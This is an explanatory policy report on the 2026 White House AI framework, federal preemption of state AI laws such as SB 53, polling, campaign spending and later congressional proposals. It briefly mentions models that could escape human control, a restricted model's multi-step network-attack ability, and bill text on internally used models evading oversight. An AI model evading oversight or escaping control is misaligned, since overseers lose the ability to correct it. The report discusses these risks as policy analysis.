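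Florida is a harder case for the White House, because the main provisions of DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" had little to do with frontier models. Minors would have needed a parent's consent to use companion chatbots, which imitate emotional relationships, and chatbots would have had to remind users that they weren't talking to a human. Companies could have been fined $50,000, though they would have had 45 days to correct most violations first. The state Senate passed the bill, but *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026) reported that the administration had contacted Daniel Perez, the speaker of the state House, to discourage it.

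Perez refused to bring the bill to a vote in March, and his chamber rejected it again in an April special session (Axios, *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills*, 2026). The White House may not have been the reason, since the House under Perez opposed most of DeSantis's ideas. Officials might also have disliked other parts of the bill, such as its limits on government contracts and on selling users' data. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance called the bill "troublingly broad and vague" in *Profile in Courage* (2026).

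Neither intervention violated the order. The exemption for child safety applies only to the recommendations for Congress, as a National Education Policy Center post criticizing Sacks pointed out. Pfefferkorn had predicted that officials would respect it more widely anyway, partly because fighting child-safety laws looks terrible. Sacks had encouraged that expectation by saying of children's safety, "We're not pushing back on that," but the administration did push back in Florida, at least.

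### Artists and the courts

Carson's case is weaker for artists. AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Whether they need permission depends largely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works and that judges apply case by case. In Part III, the White House said it believes training is legal but told Congress to leave the question to the courts.

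Carson replied that this only sounds neutral, because it leaves poorly paid writers and musicians to fight some of the richest companies in the world, one lawsuit at a time. Delay also favors the companies, which can go on training while the cases continue. Still, leaving a disputed point of copyright law to judges is an ordinary way to respect copyright, and the White House also told Congress not to settle the question in the companies' favor.

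The Foundation for American Innovation defends this part of the framework, calling fair use perhaps America's greatest institutional advantage in AI. It also says that the courts and most copyright experts already accept training as fair use, which overstates how settled the law was. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *We Still Need a Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, which is not hostile to the industry, describes a ruling that training was fair use but that obtaining the works without authorization was piracy, for which the company could owe damages. Creators can therefore win in court over how a company obtained their work, but perhaps not over training, the question they care about most.

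Carson leaves out two recommendations that were meant to help creators. The White House asked Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate payment from AI companies as a group. Competitors who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law unless Congress exempts them. Transformer listed this exemption among the caveats that protect AI companies, but it protects the rights holders. In the next sentence, the White House limits the proposal by telling Congress not to say when a company needs a license. If the courts decide that training is fair use, a company can refuse to pay, and musicians will have little leverage even if they bargain together.

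The White House also asked Congress to consider protecting people against AI copies of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, news and other protected speech. This would help singers and actors, but it isn't copyright protection, which covers works and not a person's voice. In June the administration followed up by including the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas, among the measures it offered in exchange for preemption.

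"Broken promise" is too strong in the artists' case. Trump had promised to respect copyrights, but he never promised that artists would be paid for training data. Carson still had good reason to call the framework a poor deal for them.

### Who pays for the power

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. A ratepayer is a customer of an electric utility. The companies agreed to build, bring or buy new power generation for their data centers and to pay for the equipment that delivers the power, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Sacks described the pledge as a promise that new data centers would not raise electricity prices for households. The Associated Press noted in the headline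 of *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) that Trump "offers few details".

Carson rightly criticized the pledge as non-binding. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes it as the industry's own commitment, not a legal mandate. But this is an odd complaint about the framework, which asked Congress to "ensure" that new AI data centers don't increase households' electricity costs. A law that did this would bind every company, including those that never signed the pledge. It would be narrower than the pledge in one respect. The pledge also covers commercial customers, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, whereas a law that protected only households might leave a bakery paying more for electricity.

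Carson's better argument is that bills could rise even if companies keep the pledge. He wrote that supplying their own power covers only a fraction of what data centers need, because data centers also increase demand for transmission lines, fuel and land. He understates the pledge a little, since the companies also promised to pay for the grid upgrades needed to connect their data centers. But a gas plant built for a data center competes for fuel with the plants that serve everyone else, and if that raises the price of gas, household bills go up too.

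Data centers can also lower other customers' bills, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed and a large new customer that pays its share can reduce what everyone else owes. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that some data centers could use less power when demand is high and help pay for new transmission lines. Carson cites energy experts who say data centers are pushing prices up, and a projection that they might account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand by 2030. Growth in demand doesn't necessarily raise bills, however, and neither Carson nor the foundation gives a figure for how much data centers have raised or lowered household bills.

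The order exempted state laws on data center infrastructure. The framework keeps zoning powers but does not mention other state rules, such as those on data centers' water use. Many of these rules are probably general enough to survive. Winters, who disliked most of the framework, approved of its aim of protecting household bills but doubted that the administration would pursue it.

The White House mostly kept its promise to communities on paper. Whether that protects anyone depends on how Congress would define a cost increase "as a result of" a data center and who would have to prove it.

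### What the promise left out

Carson's article says very little about catastrophic risk and never mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although ARI works on such dangers. This is partly because he chose to argue that the White House had broken a promise, and Trump had promised nothing about frontier risk.

Child safety and catastrophic risk were closely connected in practice. The same clause would stop a state from requiring either safety tests for children or tests for help with biological weapons. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have made the same companies publish a plan for each subject, and the White House opposed both in one sentence.

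## What did other safety groups say, and was the public with them?

Like Carson, other AI safety advocates said little about catastrophic risk in March. They criticized the framework mainly for what it would do to families, workers and consumers. Some also said that voters were overwhelmingly on their side, but the polls only partly support that claim.

### What each group put first

Michael Kleinman of FLI responded on 22 March in the statement that Jones published. He accused technology companies and their allies in the administration of trying to block state AI laws while AI "ravages families, eliminates jobs, and threatens to replace humans wholesale". He mentioned the pressure on Utah over its child-safety bill and said the framework came at the expense of "our kids, our communities, and our jobs".

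FLI exists to reduce extreme risks, but Kleinman did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. He also didn't point out that the framework put no duties on frontier developers. The closest he came to raising an extreme risk was the phrase "replace humans wholesale". Most readers would probably take that to be about work, because it comes straight after a remark about jobs, though people who know FLI might read it as a warning about humans losing control to machines.

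Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, criticized the framework on liability, saying the proposals provided "no path to accountability" for harm from AI, according to Gold in *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*. That is too sweeping, because states could still sue AI companies under general fraud or consumer protection laws. It is more accurate for frontier risk, since a developer that tested its models carelessly would probably not be held accountable until someone was hurt.

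In *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*, Mollenkamp quoted Carson making nearly the same complaint, that companies would get another chance to launch harmful products "with no accountability". MacKenzie went further in a press release from Carson's group, ARI, writing that the proposal would shield AI companies from liability under both state and federal law. The federal part of this claim is hard to find in the framework, whose clause on third parties' crimes restricts only the states.

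The advocacy group Encode followed the same pattern in a later dispute. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was a central figure behind SB 53. But when Representative Lori Trahan was negotiating with Republicans over a federal AI bill, Encode joined a petition against preemption that barely mentioned such risks. Its co-executive director, Adam Billen, said in a press release that Encode republished that freezing Massachusetts's efforts would leave "children, families, and workers more vulnerable". ARI's spokesman listed the same three groups in the same order.

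### Why they talked about everyday harms

None of the groups explained this emphasis in its statement. One likely reason is that the White House document they were answering began with children and communities and had a part on jobs. Kleinman's "our kids, our communities, and our jobs" closely follows that list. He may have wanted to deny the administration credit on the subjects it had chosen, and a complaint about missing incident reports wouldn't have done that.

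The groups also needed allies. Encode leads a coalition of "family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors, and AI safety researchers", according to the description of a podcast interview with Revanur that Encode reproduces. A statement about chatbots and children appeals to most of that coalition, while the researchers are the main audience for one about models that deceive their developers.

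The groups seem to have fitted their message to the debate they were in. It is less likely that they were hiding their main concern, because in September FLI publicly demanded that AI companies limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. FLI was responding to a statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models, so the subject was already extreme risk.

They may also have thought that voters cared more about everyday harms. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, 61% of adults expected AI to harm children's safety online over the next ten years and 58% expected it to harm employment. The survey did not ask about catastrophic risk, so it can't show that voters cared about it less. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed likely voters in June and found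 that 84% agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should address it. People tend to agree with such statements when they aren't shown the opposing view, but the result is at least some evidence that the groups could have raised the subject without putting voters off.

The emphasis on children had a drawback, because the White House could answer a case that was mostly about children by offering a law about children in exchange for preemption. In June it offered roughly that. Such a deal could satisfy many of the groups' allies and still leave frontier developers without any federal safety duties.

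### Who would accept preemption on some terms

The groups sounded more united in March than they were. Kleinman rejected a framework with preemption "without meaningful guardrails", which leaves open the possibility that he would accept preemption with them. He didn't define "meaningful guardrails", which could cover anything from age checks to compulsory testing of frontier models. In the notes he placed above his statement, Jones set no such condition and treated preemption itself as the problem.

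Carson was more explicit in July. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) quotes him as saying that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington came up with a "comprehensive federal approach". This is close to Mowshowitz's position, though Mowshowitz would have settled for an exception for state laws on frontier risk.

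The Alliance for Secure AI also wanted a federal law. In an August article in Fortune (2026), the group's senior policy manager warned Congress not to let the dispute over preemption derail a federal framework that the country needed. The manager complained that AI developers lacked clear legal obligations and that the public couldn't easily tell who was responsible for overseeing the most advanced systems. This criticism addressed the gap in the March framework much more directly than Steinhauser's remark about accountability had.

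Rob Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, took a harder line in the Massachusetts petition. He wanted Trahan to abandon "any consideration of federal preemption" and argued that modest federal rules would soon become outdated and then stop states from responding to new harms. This is a serious objection even to a good federal law, because AI changes much faster than Congress legislates. A federal law could partly address this objection by setting a minimum that states may exceed, or by expiring after a few years.

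Encode's position is less clear. Billen urged Trahan to oppose "this preemption legislation", which leaves open whether he would have accepted a stronger bill. Safety groups could therefore oppose the framework together while disagreeing about what should replace it, and the disagreement would become apparent only when someone offered them real federal rules.

### Was preemption "insanely unpopular"?

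Jones wrote that preemption was "insanely unpopular" and that poll after poll had shown that nobody but the big technology companies liked it. Pollsters have asked about it in very different ways. The table gives four results, two of them from polls whose sponsors have a stake in the answer.

| Sponsor and dates | Sample | What people had to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, with YouGov, November 2025 | 1,000 voters | Support or oppose Congress using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating" AI | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
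| TechNet, with Morning Consult, 22–24 November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Whether the federal government or the states should "take the lead" on regulating AI | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Whether states may regulate AI always, never, or until Congress passes a law | 20% always, 16% never, 50% until Congress acts, 14% not sure |

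The first two polls date from the same month, so a change in public opinion can't explain why they had opposite results. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and family life, has repeatedly warned against preemption. Respondents to its *Poll* judged a proposal that would take power away from the states. They were also told that Congress might put it in a military bill, a tactic some of them probably disliked whatever they thought of AI.

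The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, which represents technology companies, contrasted a national policy with 50 states "mandating" their own, which makes the states sound like the problem. The question didn't mention that a national policy might cancel state laws or contain very few rules. Respondents also couldn't say they were unsure. When a similar question about a national standard in the same survey gave them that option, 19% had no opinion.

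Toward the end of the survey, TechNet asked the same people to choose again, after they had read a series of statements mostly favoring a national standard. Several statements mentioned the 1,000 state bills or competition with China, and only one briefly gave the case for letting states lead. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%, so the statements made little difference compared with the wording of the choice.

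A person could give the majority answer in both polls without contradiction, because they might want one good national law and still object to Congress blocking the states before it has written one. TechNet's own poll gives some support for this reading, as 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

Both sponsors also overstated their results. The Institute for Family Studies claimed that majorities "across parties" rejected preemption, but only 43% of Trump voters did, while 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. TechNet reported in its summary that 68% thought states should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about *national* security standards, which few people would expect a state to set. While Congress was debating a pause on state AI laws, TechNet's president, Linda Moore,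 then urged it to act, citing a similar result from another TechNet poll. In that poll, 76% favored a single national policy, but respondents had not been choosing whether to pause state laws.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center had no obvious stake in the answer and had the best sample. It used SSRS, an independent research company, to survey a nationally representative group. More than three times as many people wanted the federal government to take the lead as wanted the states to, and Republicans and Democrats were equally unlikely to choose the states. This is awkward for groups that defend state laws, although wanting the federal government to lead doesn't rule out a role for the states. A third of respondents weren't sure, which suggests that many had no firm view on how to divide the work.

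The AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, came closest to asking about the real dispute because it offered a middle option. Question 25 of its *AI Toplines* (2026) let people say that states should be allowed to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation". Half of respondents chose this, and it was the most popular answer in both parties. Even among Republicans, only 20% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

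The institute added the middle answer to the pro-state answer and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. An opponent could just as fairly add it to the anti-state answer and report that 66% didn't want states to keep regulating once Congress had acted. The middle answer also didn't specify what the federal law should contain. If Congress had enacted the framework as written, the White House could have claimed that the condition was met.

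Those voters would probably have been disappointed with the framework, though. In the same survey, 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards for advanced models to no regulation, and 65% preferred compulsory government review of such models before release to voluntary review. The framework proposed neither. The survey took place after Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model because of its cyberattack capabilities, so opinion may have been somewhat different in March.

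Preemption was therefore unpopular when it meant blocking state laws with no federal law in place, but much less unpopular when it meant a national standard. Jones was wrong to say that nobody outside the big companies supported it, since even the Institute for Family Studies found that about a fifth of voters did. In January, the same institute's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reported that 62% of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI's use in businesses and at home. That is good evidence that voters opposed the framework's limits on state rules about use, but it doesn't show what they thought of its ban on regulating development, which matters most for SB 53.

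Kleinman claimed that "huge majorities" in both parties were demanding guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's results support him, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing mandatory standards. But the alternative was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal, and few people will choose that. Annenberg asked more neutrally whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Only 53% of Republicans said too little, compared with 77% of Democrats, and 38% of Republicans were satisfied. So a majority of Republicans, though not a huge one, wanted more regulation before the framework came out.

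Representative Ted Lieu told CNBC that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", a more careful description of the politics than either side's pollsters gave.

### The money behind each side

Both sides also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

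Leading the Future, the industry's group, told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, partly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. It had spent more than $24 million on primary elections by the end of June 2026. Andreessen Horowitz also had a direct interest in the March framework, and Gold reported that the firm's head of government affairs called it "a big step".

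Carson leads the main group on the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit with several PACs. By the end of June, it had raised $80 million and spent $20 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million, but a spokesman said the group could use that money only to educate the public about AI policy. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, but Anthropic announced this gift itself. Carson said employees of OpenAI and Google had also given money.

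Not all of the first news reports on the framework mentioned this connection. CNN introduced Carson as the head of the "Anthropic-backed" group and quoted him comparing the plan to saccharine, "empty of nutrition" and "probably carcinogenic". Mollenkamp, writing the same day, described him only as the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman. Both descriptions were correct, but Mollenkamp's left out that an AI company had funded another of Carson's organizations.

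The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Manhattan Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favor stricter AI rules spent more than $18 million supporting him, about $12 million of it from Public First Action, according to a Politico article that Encode republished. Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. Safety advocates spent more than twice as much as the industry in this race, although they often present themselves as outmatched by its money. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", which Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed as a loser's spin.

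The groups' positions were closer than their spending suggests. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that his group opposed state AI laws as such and pointed out that it supported the final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened. So by July, the industry's main election group supported one of the two state laws on frontier risk that the framework would probably have overridden. Leading the Future still wanted a single national standard, while Public First Action had fought attempts to override state laws. But Carson's terms for accepting preemption left the two sides some room to agree.

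These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so it might gain from safety rules that cost it less than its competitors. But readers can check Carson's complaint that the framework leaves AI developers without accountability against the document. Leading the Future's donors would save money under lighter rules, but 50 conflicting laws would still burden a small company. That burden is a weak argument against SB 53, though, because most of the law's duties apply only to large developers.

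## How did the framework's supporters answer the missing safety rules?

Many supporters never mentioned the missing rules. They wrote about the cost of state laws, competition with China or the protections for children, and either ignored or dismissed frontier risk. The most useful replies came from a smaller group who wanted Congress to override state AI laws but also took frontier risk seriously.

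### Supporters who saw the gap

On 26 March, the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that had attacked the Blackburn draft, called the framework real progress. But it noted that the White House had not asked for whistleblower protections, or for transparency or safety testing requirements for frontier companies. It wanted Congress to make transparency duties national "sooner rather than later". Mowshowitz would probably have listed much the same omissions, but he judged the framework as an offer and found almost nothing in it, while the foundation saw "an anchor for negotiations" that Congress could improve.

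Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the foundation who had worked in the Trump administration, praised the framework's free speech section on the day of the release. In a post reproduced in Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), he agreed that Congress should stop the government from coercing AI developers and users. Mowshowitz counted him as a supporter, but the post covers only the free speech section.

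The section mattered because the Department of War was then in court over its treatment of Anthropic, and the foundation told the administration to "heed its own advice". On 26 March a federal judge temporarily blocked the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The dispute gives people who fear government coercion a reason to be wary of strong federal safety rules, because an agency that can delay a model's release could use that power against a company it dislikes. A requirement to publish safety plans would give officials much less power to abuse.

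Ball's post didn't mention the missing safety rules, but he had proposed some himself in autumn 2025. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he outlined a federal law that would require frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks.

Mowshowitz also reported and agreed with policy analyst Samuel Hammond's view that the framework was a large improvement over Senator Blackburn's draft. This preference is poor evidence that Hammond was content with the missing safety rules. The draft had a compulsory testing program for frontier models, which the framework lacked, but it also had sweeping provisions on copyright and Section 230. Someone who wanted frontier rules could still reject the draft because of those provisions.

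### Supporters who did not miss the rules

Adam Thierer asked for no additional safety rules. In the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, he praised the administration's "try-first" approach and contrasted it with Blackburn's "regulate-first" bill, which he said "flirts with the idea of nationalization of AI labs". He expected many state laws to survive, but wrote that preemption would apply especially to "matters involving large frontier AI labs and models". He and Mowshowitz agreed that the White House wanted this, but Thierer welcomed it.

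Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, wrote in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* that the United States would not lead "by regulating from a place of fear". He wanted policy to target "real harms", such as AI-enabled fraud. He also praised the White House for avoiding "sweeping age verification requirements", although the framework does ask Congress to require age checks, which are fairly weak.

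Alliance for the Future's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* more bluntly called the framework a serious effort to protect people from "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones", but didn't say which harms were imaginary. The group presumably meant at least some of the dangers that safety advocates describe, since it also criticized "those who fear the future". Neither Castro nor the alliance gave evidence that these dangers weren't real.

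### Is frontier risk a federal job?

The White House argued that states should stay out of AI development because it crosses state lines and affects national security. Many people who worry about frontier risk accept most of this. The foundation considers the federal government best placed to handle AI threats to national security, especially cyberattacks and biological threats. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought preempting all state AI laws was probably unnecessary, but considered model development the strongest case for federal regulation.

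Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", makes the best version of the argument. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the federal government has far more money and expertise than any state, and that only it can realistically run complex national security projects. The federal government can't build the necessary skills in a few months, so it should start before it needs them. As an example of how little a state can do, he cites Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

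But the White House did not ask Congress for the powers that this argument requires. The main federal evaluator of AI models in March 2026 was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and it tested models only with the developers' agreement. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said in May that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But developers did not have to act on the results, so a company could learn from CAISI that its model had a dangerous ability and still release the model unchanged.

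The president probably couldn't have forced companies to take part. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the most promising legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president require companies to prioritize defense contracts, offer loans and grants for producing critical materials, and collect information from industry. Ball and Frazier concluded that none of these powers clearly covers an order to hand over an AI model. President Biden had relied on the act in a 2023 order that required AI testing, but Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

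Supporters suggested a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before a model's release. Companies had a reason to agree, because a developer that skipped the tests would be blamed if cyberattacks followed. But CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, expected voluntary information-sharing to become insufficient as the costs of transparency rose for companies.

In June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, according to Bullock. The government could therefore take a model off the market with a law written for other purposes, but it had no general law requiring developers to report on their safety tests.

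Better federal oversight also doesn't require Congress to end the state duties. A developer can publish a safety framework for California and also let CAISI test its models. The national security argument supports giving federal agencies new powers, but it is a poor reason to remove California's powers before those agencies have theirs.

### How much do differing state laws cost?

Supporters worried about more than outright conflicts between state laws. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) warned that compliance costs build up as states add rules, though he also thought the framework left important gaps. Thierer feared that the most restrictive states, mainly California and New York, would set the rules for everyone. Ball had argued in 2025 that the "sheer number and variety" of state laws could distract developers and limit the technology, even if the laws never formed a patchwork.

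But state laws on frontier models were becoming more alike. New York's original act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Lawmakers cut both by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a "remarkably rapid" example of other states following California. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* expected many more states to copy the two laws, which might give developers one common standard instead of dozens of conflicting ones.

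By July, Illinois also had a frontier AI law, and Bullock described the transparency provisions in all three states as "substantially identical". Even OpenAI, which wanted Congress to preempt these laws, wrote in a June proposal that they "share common requirements". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and annotates the proposal.

The supporters could still point to real differences between the state laws. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes some of New York's provisions as a "marked departure" from California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's power to write regulations, which could make the two laws diverge again. The Illinois law is better evidence for the supporters because it also requires independent audits, which California's SB 53 does not. This is the accumulation that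 Marar described, although so far it amounts to one more duty for a few very large companies.

Ball, who wants Congress to preempt many state AI laws, wrote that a carefully drafted disclosure requirement is "not a major burden on large developers", since most frontier developers already write such documents. The cost argument is much stronger against laws like Colorado's, which would apply to ordinary businesses. Thierer nevertheless expected preemption to apply especially to the laws about frontier developers, which differed little between states and which the companies could easily afford to follow.

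### Should an outline be judged as a bill?

The White House left most of the details to Congress, even on subjects it clearly cared about. For example, the framework didn't explain how age checks should work. Axios called it a "loose AI playbook", and the Cato Institute called it "a starting point, not a final answer". A supporter could therefore reasonably say that the White House hadn't rejected transparency rules just because the framework didn't mention them.

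Congress could also propose such rules without waiting for the White House. On 26 March, Republican Mike Lawler of New York and two Democrats introduced a bill that would make developers of major AI systems disclose how they train their models, according to Axios. The framework did not expressly rule this out.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answered that the White House had been specific about child safety, intellectual property and job training, so its silence on frontier risk was "a policy choice". The document included AI youth programs at land-grant institutions and grants to small businesses, and a request that frontier developers publish their safety plans would have added only one sentence.

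The outline was also much more definite about what states would lose than about what Congress would add. The White House wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which Congress could turn into law with little drafting. It asked for a national standard "consistent with these recommendations", which companies could cite to argue against extra duties.

An outline shows what its writers want most, even though the supporters were right that nobody could predict the final law from three pages. If the framework was an opening offer, as the foundation believed, safety advocates had good reason to object immediately, because they would probably have to give something up later to get anything it left out.

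### Does existing law already cover real harms?

The Cato Institute wrote that there is "no AI exception to existing law". State attorneys general, including those of New Jersey and California, had already recognized that they could use laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against people who misuse AI.

In 2025, Ball made the more ambitious argument that the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, would serve the country well for at least a few years. It already lets people sue AI developers over harm, and he thought new laws might come too early or regulate the wrong things. His argument is persuasive for harms that happen often and have identifiable victims, such as scams and defective products, because courts and companies can learn from each case.

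The argument for relying on lawsuits is less persuasive for catastrophes. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage could exceed everything its developer owned, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak a deterrent. The victims would also have to find out what the company had known about the model. SB 53 makes large developers publish some of that information in advance and requires reports of certain incidents in which nobody has been hurt and nobody could sue.

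Ball accepted part of this criticism. He thought the evidence that frontier models could help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology justified "modest policy action", so his plan added a disclosure duty to existing liability law.

The framework's clause on third parties' unlawful conduct would also weaken the state liability law that this argument depends on, at least if courts applied the clause to victims' lawsuits. Ball's plan, by contrast, kept the common law in place. Supporters who think existing law is enough should want the clause removed or narrowed, but neither Castro nor the Alliance for the Future mentioned the problem.

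The alliance's remark about "speculative or imaginary" harms looked worse in April, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. According to Ball and Frazier, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work they say would take people 20 hours. Large cyberattacks were one of the main dangers safety advocates had warned about. The alliance couldn't have known about Mythos's abilities in March, though, and a model's skill at hacking doesn't prove that models will help build biological weapons or escape human control.

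### Preemption first, or safety rules first?

According to the foundation, the fight over the moratorium had produced a "deviously simple" consensus that Congress shouldn't preempt state AI laws without a national framework. Almost everyone in the debate could agree because the consensus didn't specify what the framework must contain. Thierer could accept a light-touch standard with no safety duties for frontier developers, while Mowshowitz could accept one only if the states kept their own laws on frontier risk.

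The deeper disagreement was over whether to accept preemption before safety rules were negotiated or refuse it until Congress had written them. None of these supporters openly argued for accepting preemption first, and the foundation wanted Congress to add safety rules to the national standard. But the White House asked for preemption and proposed no duties for frontier developers, so anyone who supported the framework as written was, in practice, accepting preemption first.

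Supporters had a decent reason to negotiate despite the missing safety rules. The Institute for Law & AI had predicted in 2025 that a new moratorium would need to come with substantive federal policy to have a realistic chance of passing. If so, advocates who joined the negotiations might get safety rules in the same law. Refusing to negotiate could also leave the country without legislation, and Bullock warns that national security officials would then keep handling frontier models case by case, as they did with Fable 5.

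Congress could preempt state laws much faster than federal agencies could replace them. Khan identified this danger in OpenAI's June proposal, even though the proposal included federal duties. Congress could end the state laws immediately, but the government would need years to develop methods for measuring some of the risks and to find qualified assessors, which would leave a gap in regulation. The March framework included no federal system, so the gap could have been permanent.

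Accepting a bad deal would be a more serious mistake for the advocates than refusing a good one. If they refused a good deal, SB 53 would stay in force and developers would keep publishing their safety plans, though other states might pass worse laws in the meantime. If they accepted preemption and Congress never returned to the subject, no American law would specifically require frontier developers to disclose how they test their models for catastrophic risks.

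Ball's plan would have reduced this danger by putting both parts in one law. Its disclosure duties would have been permanent, while its ban on new state laws in several areas of AI policy would have expired after three years. Companies that wanted to keep the ban would have had to ask Congress to renew it. Ball would also have applied the frontier safety duty to companies that spend a lot on AI research, whatever their revenue. That could cover Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't plan to release any product until it has built superintelligence. Most of SB 53's duties wouldn't apply to such a company until its revenue passed the law's threshold.

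Bullock would also accept narrow preemption. He thinks Congress could reasonably replace state rules on catastrophic risk with strong federal rules on the same subjects, but he opposes a broad ban on state laws about AI development. But the federal rules he favors would probably conflict with the framework. They depend on turning CAISI into a regulatory agency with broad rulemaking power, and the White House had advised Congress against any new federal rulemaking body for AI.

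## Did later federal proposals supply what the advocates said was missing?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written bills that covered most of what the advocates had found missing in March, but Congress had passed none of them. The table compares the later proposals on the five points the advocates raised in March: duties on developers, testing, enforcement, liability and whether state laws would stay in force.

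| Proposal | Duties on developers | Testing | Enforcement | New liability | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | None | Voluntary federal review | None | None | Unaffected |
| Great American AI Act draft, 4 June | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Compulsory outside audits | Fines up to $1 million per day; injunctions | None reported | Laws on AI development overridden for three years |
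| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Compulsory outside audits | Government could suspend a model | None reported | New duties barred in three areas |
| Senate draft, reported in September | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Disputed | Government could block a release | Unclear | Overridden |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, by promise only | Outside auditors, by promise only | None | None | Unaffected |
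| Revised FRONTIER Act, 19 November | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | Government could block dangerous models | None reported | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft, 2 December | Government-set safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block a release | Developers liable for their models' unintended acts | Stronger laws survive |
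| MONITOR Act, 3 December | Approval needed before release | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval | None reported | Stronger laws survive |

### A voluntary review and a bipartisan draft

The order that Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models before their release. This went only slightly further than the March framework, because CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, was already evaluating unreleased models by agreement with developers. A developer that took part could presumably still release its model whatever the reviewers found.

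Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. It was much closer to what the advocates wanted. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models from theft, and handle the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that these developers would have to publish a safety report before deploying each new model and submit to audits by private "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI.

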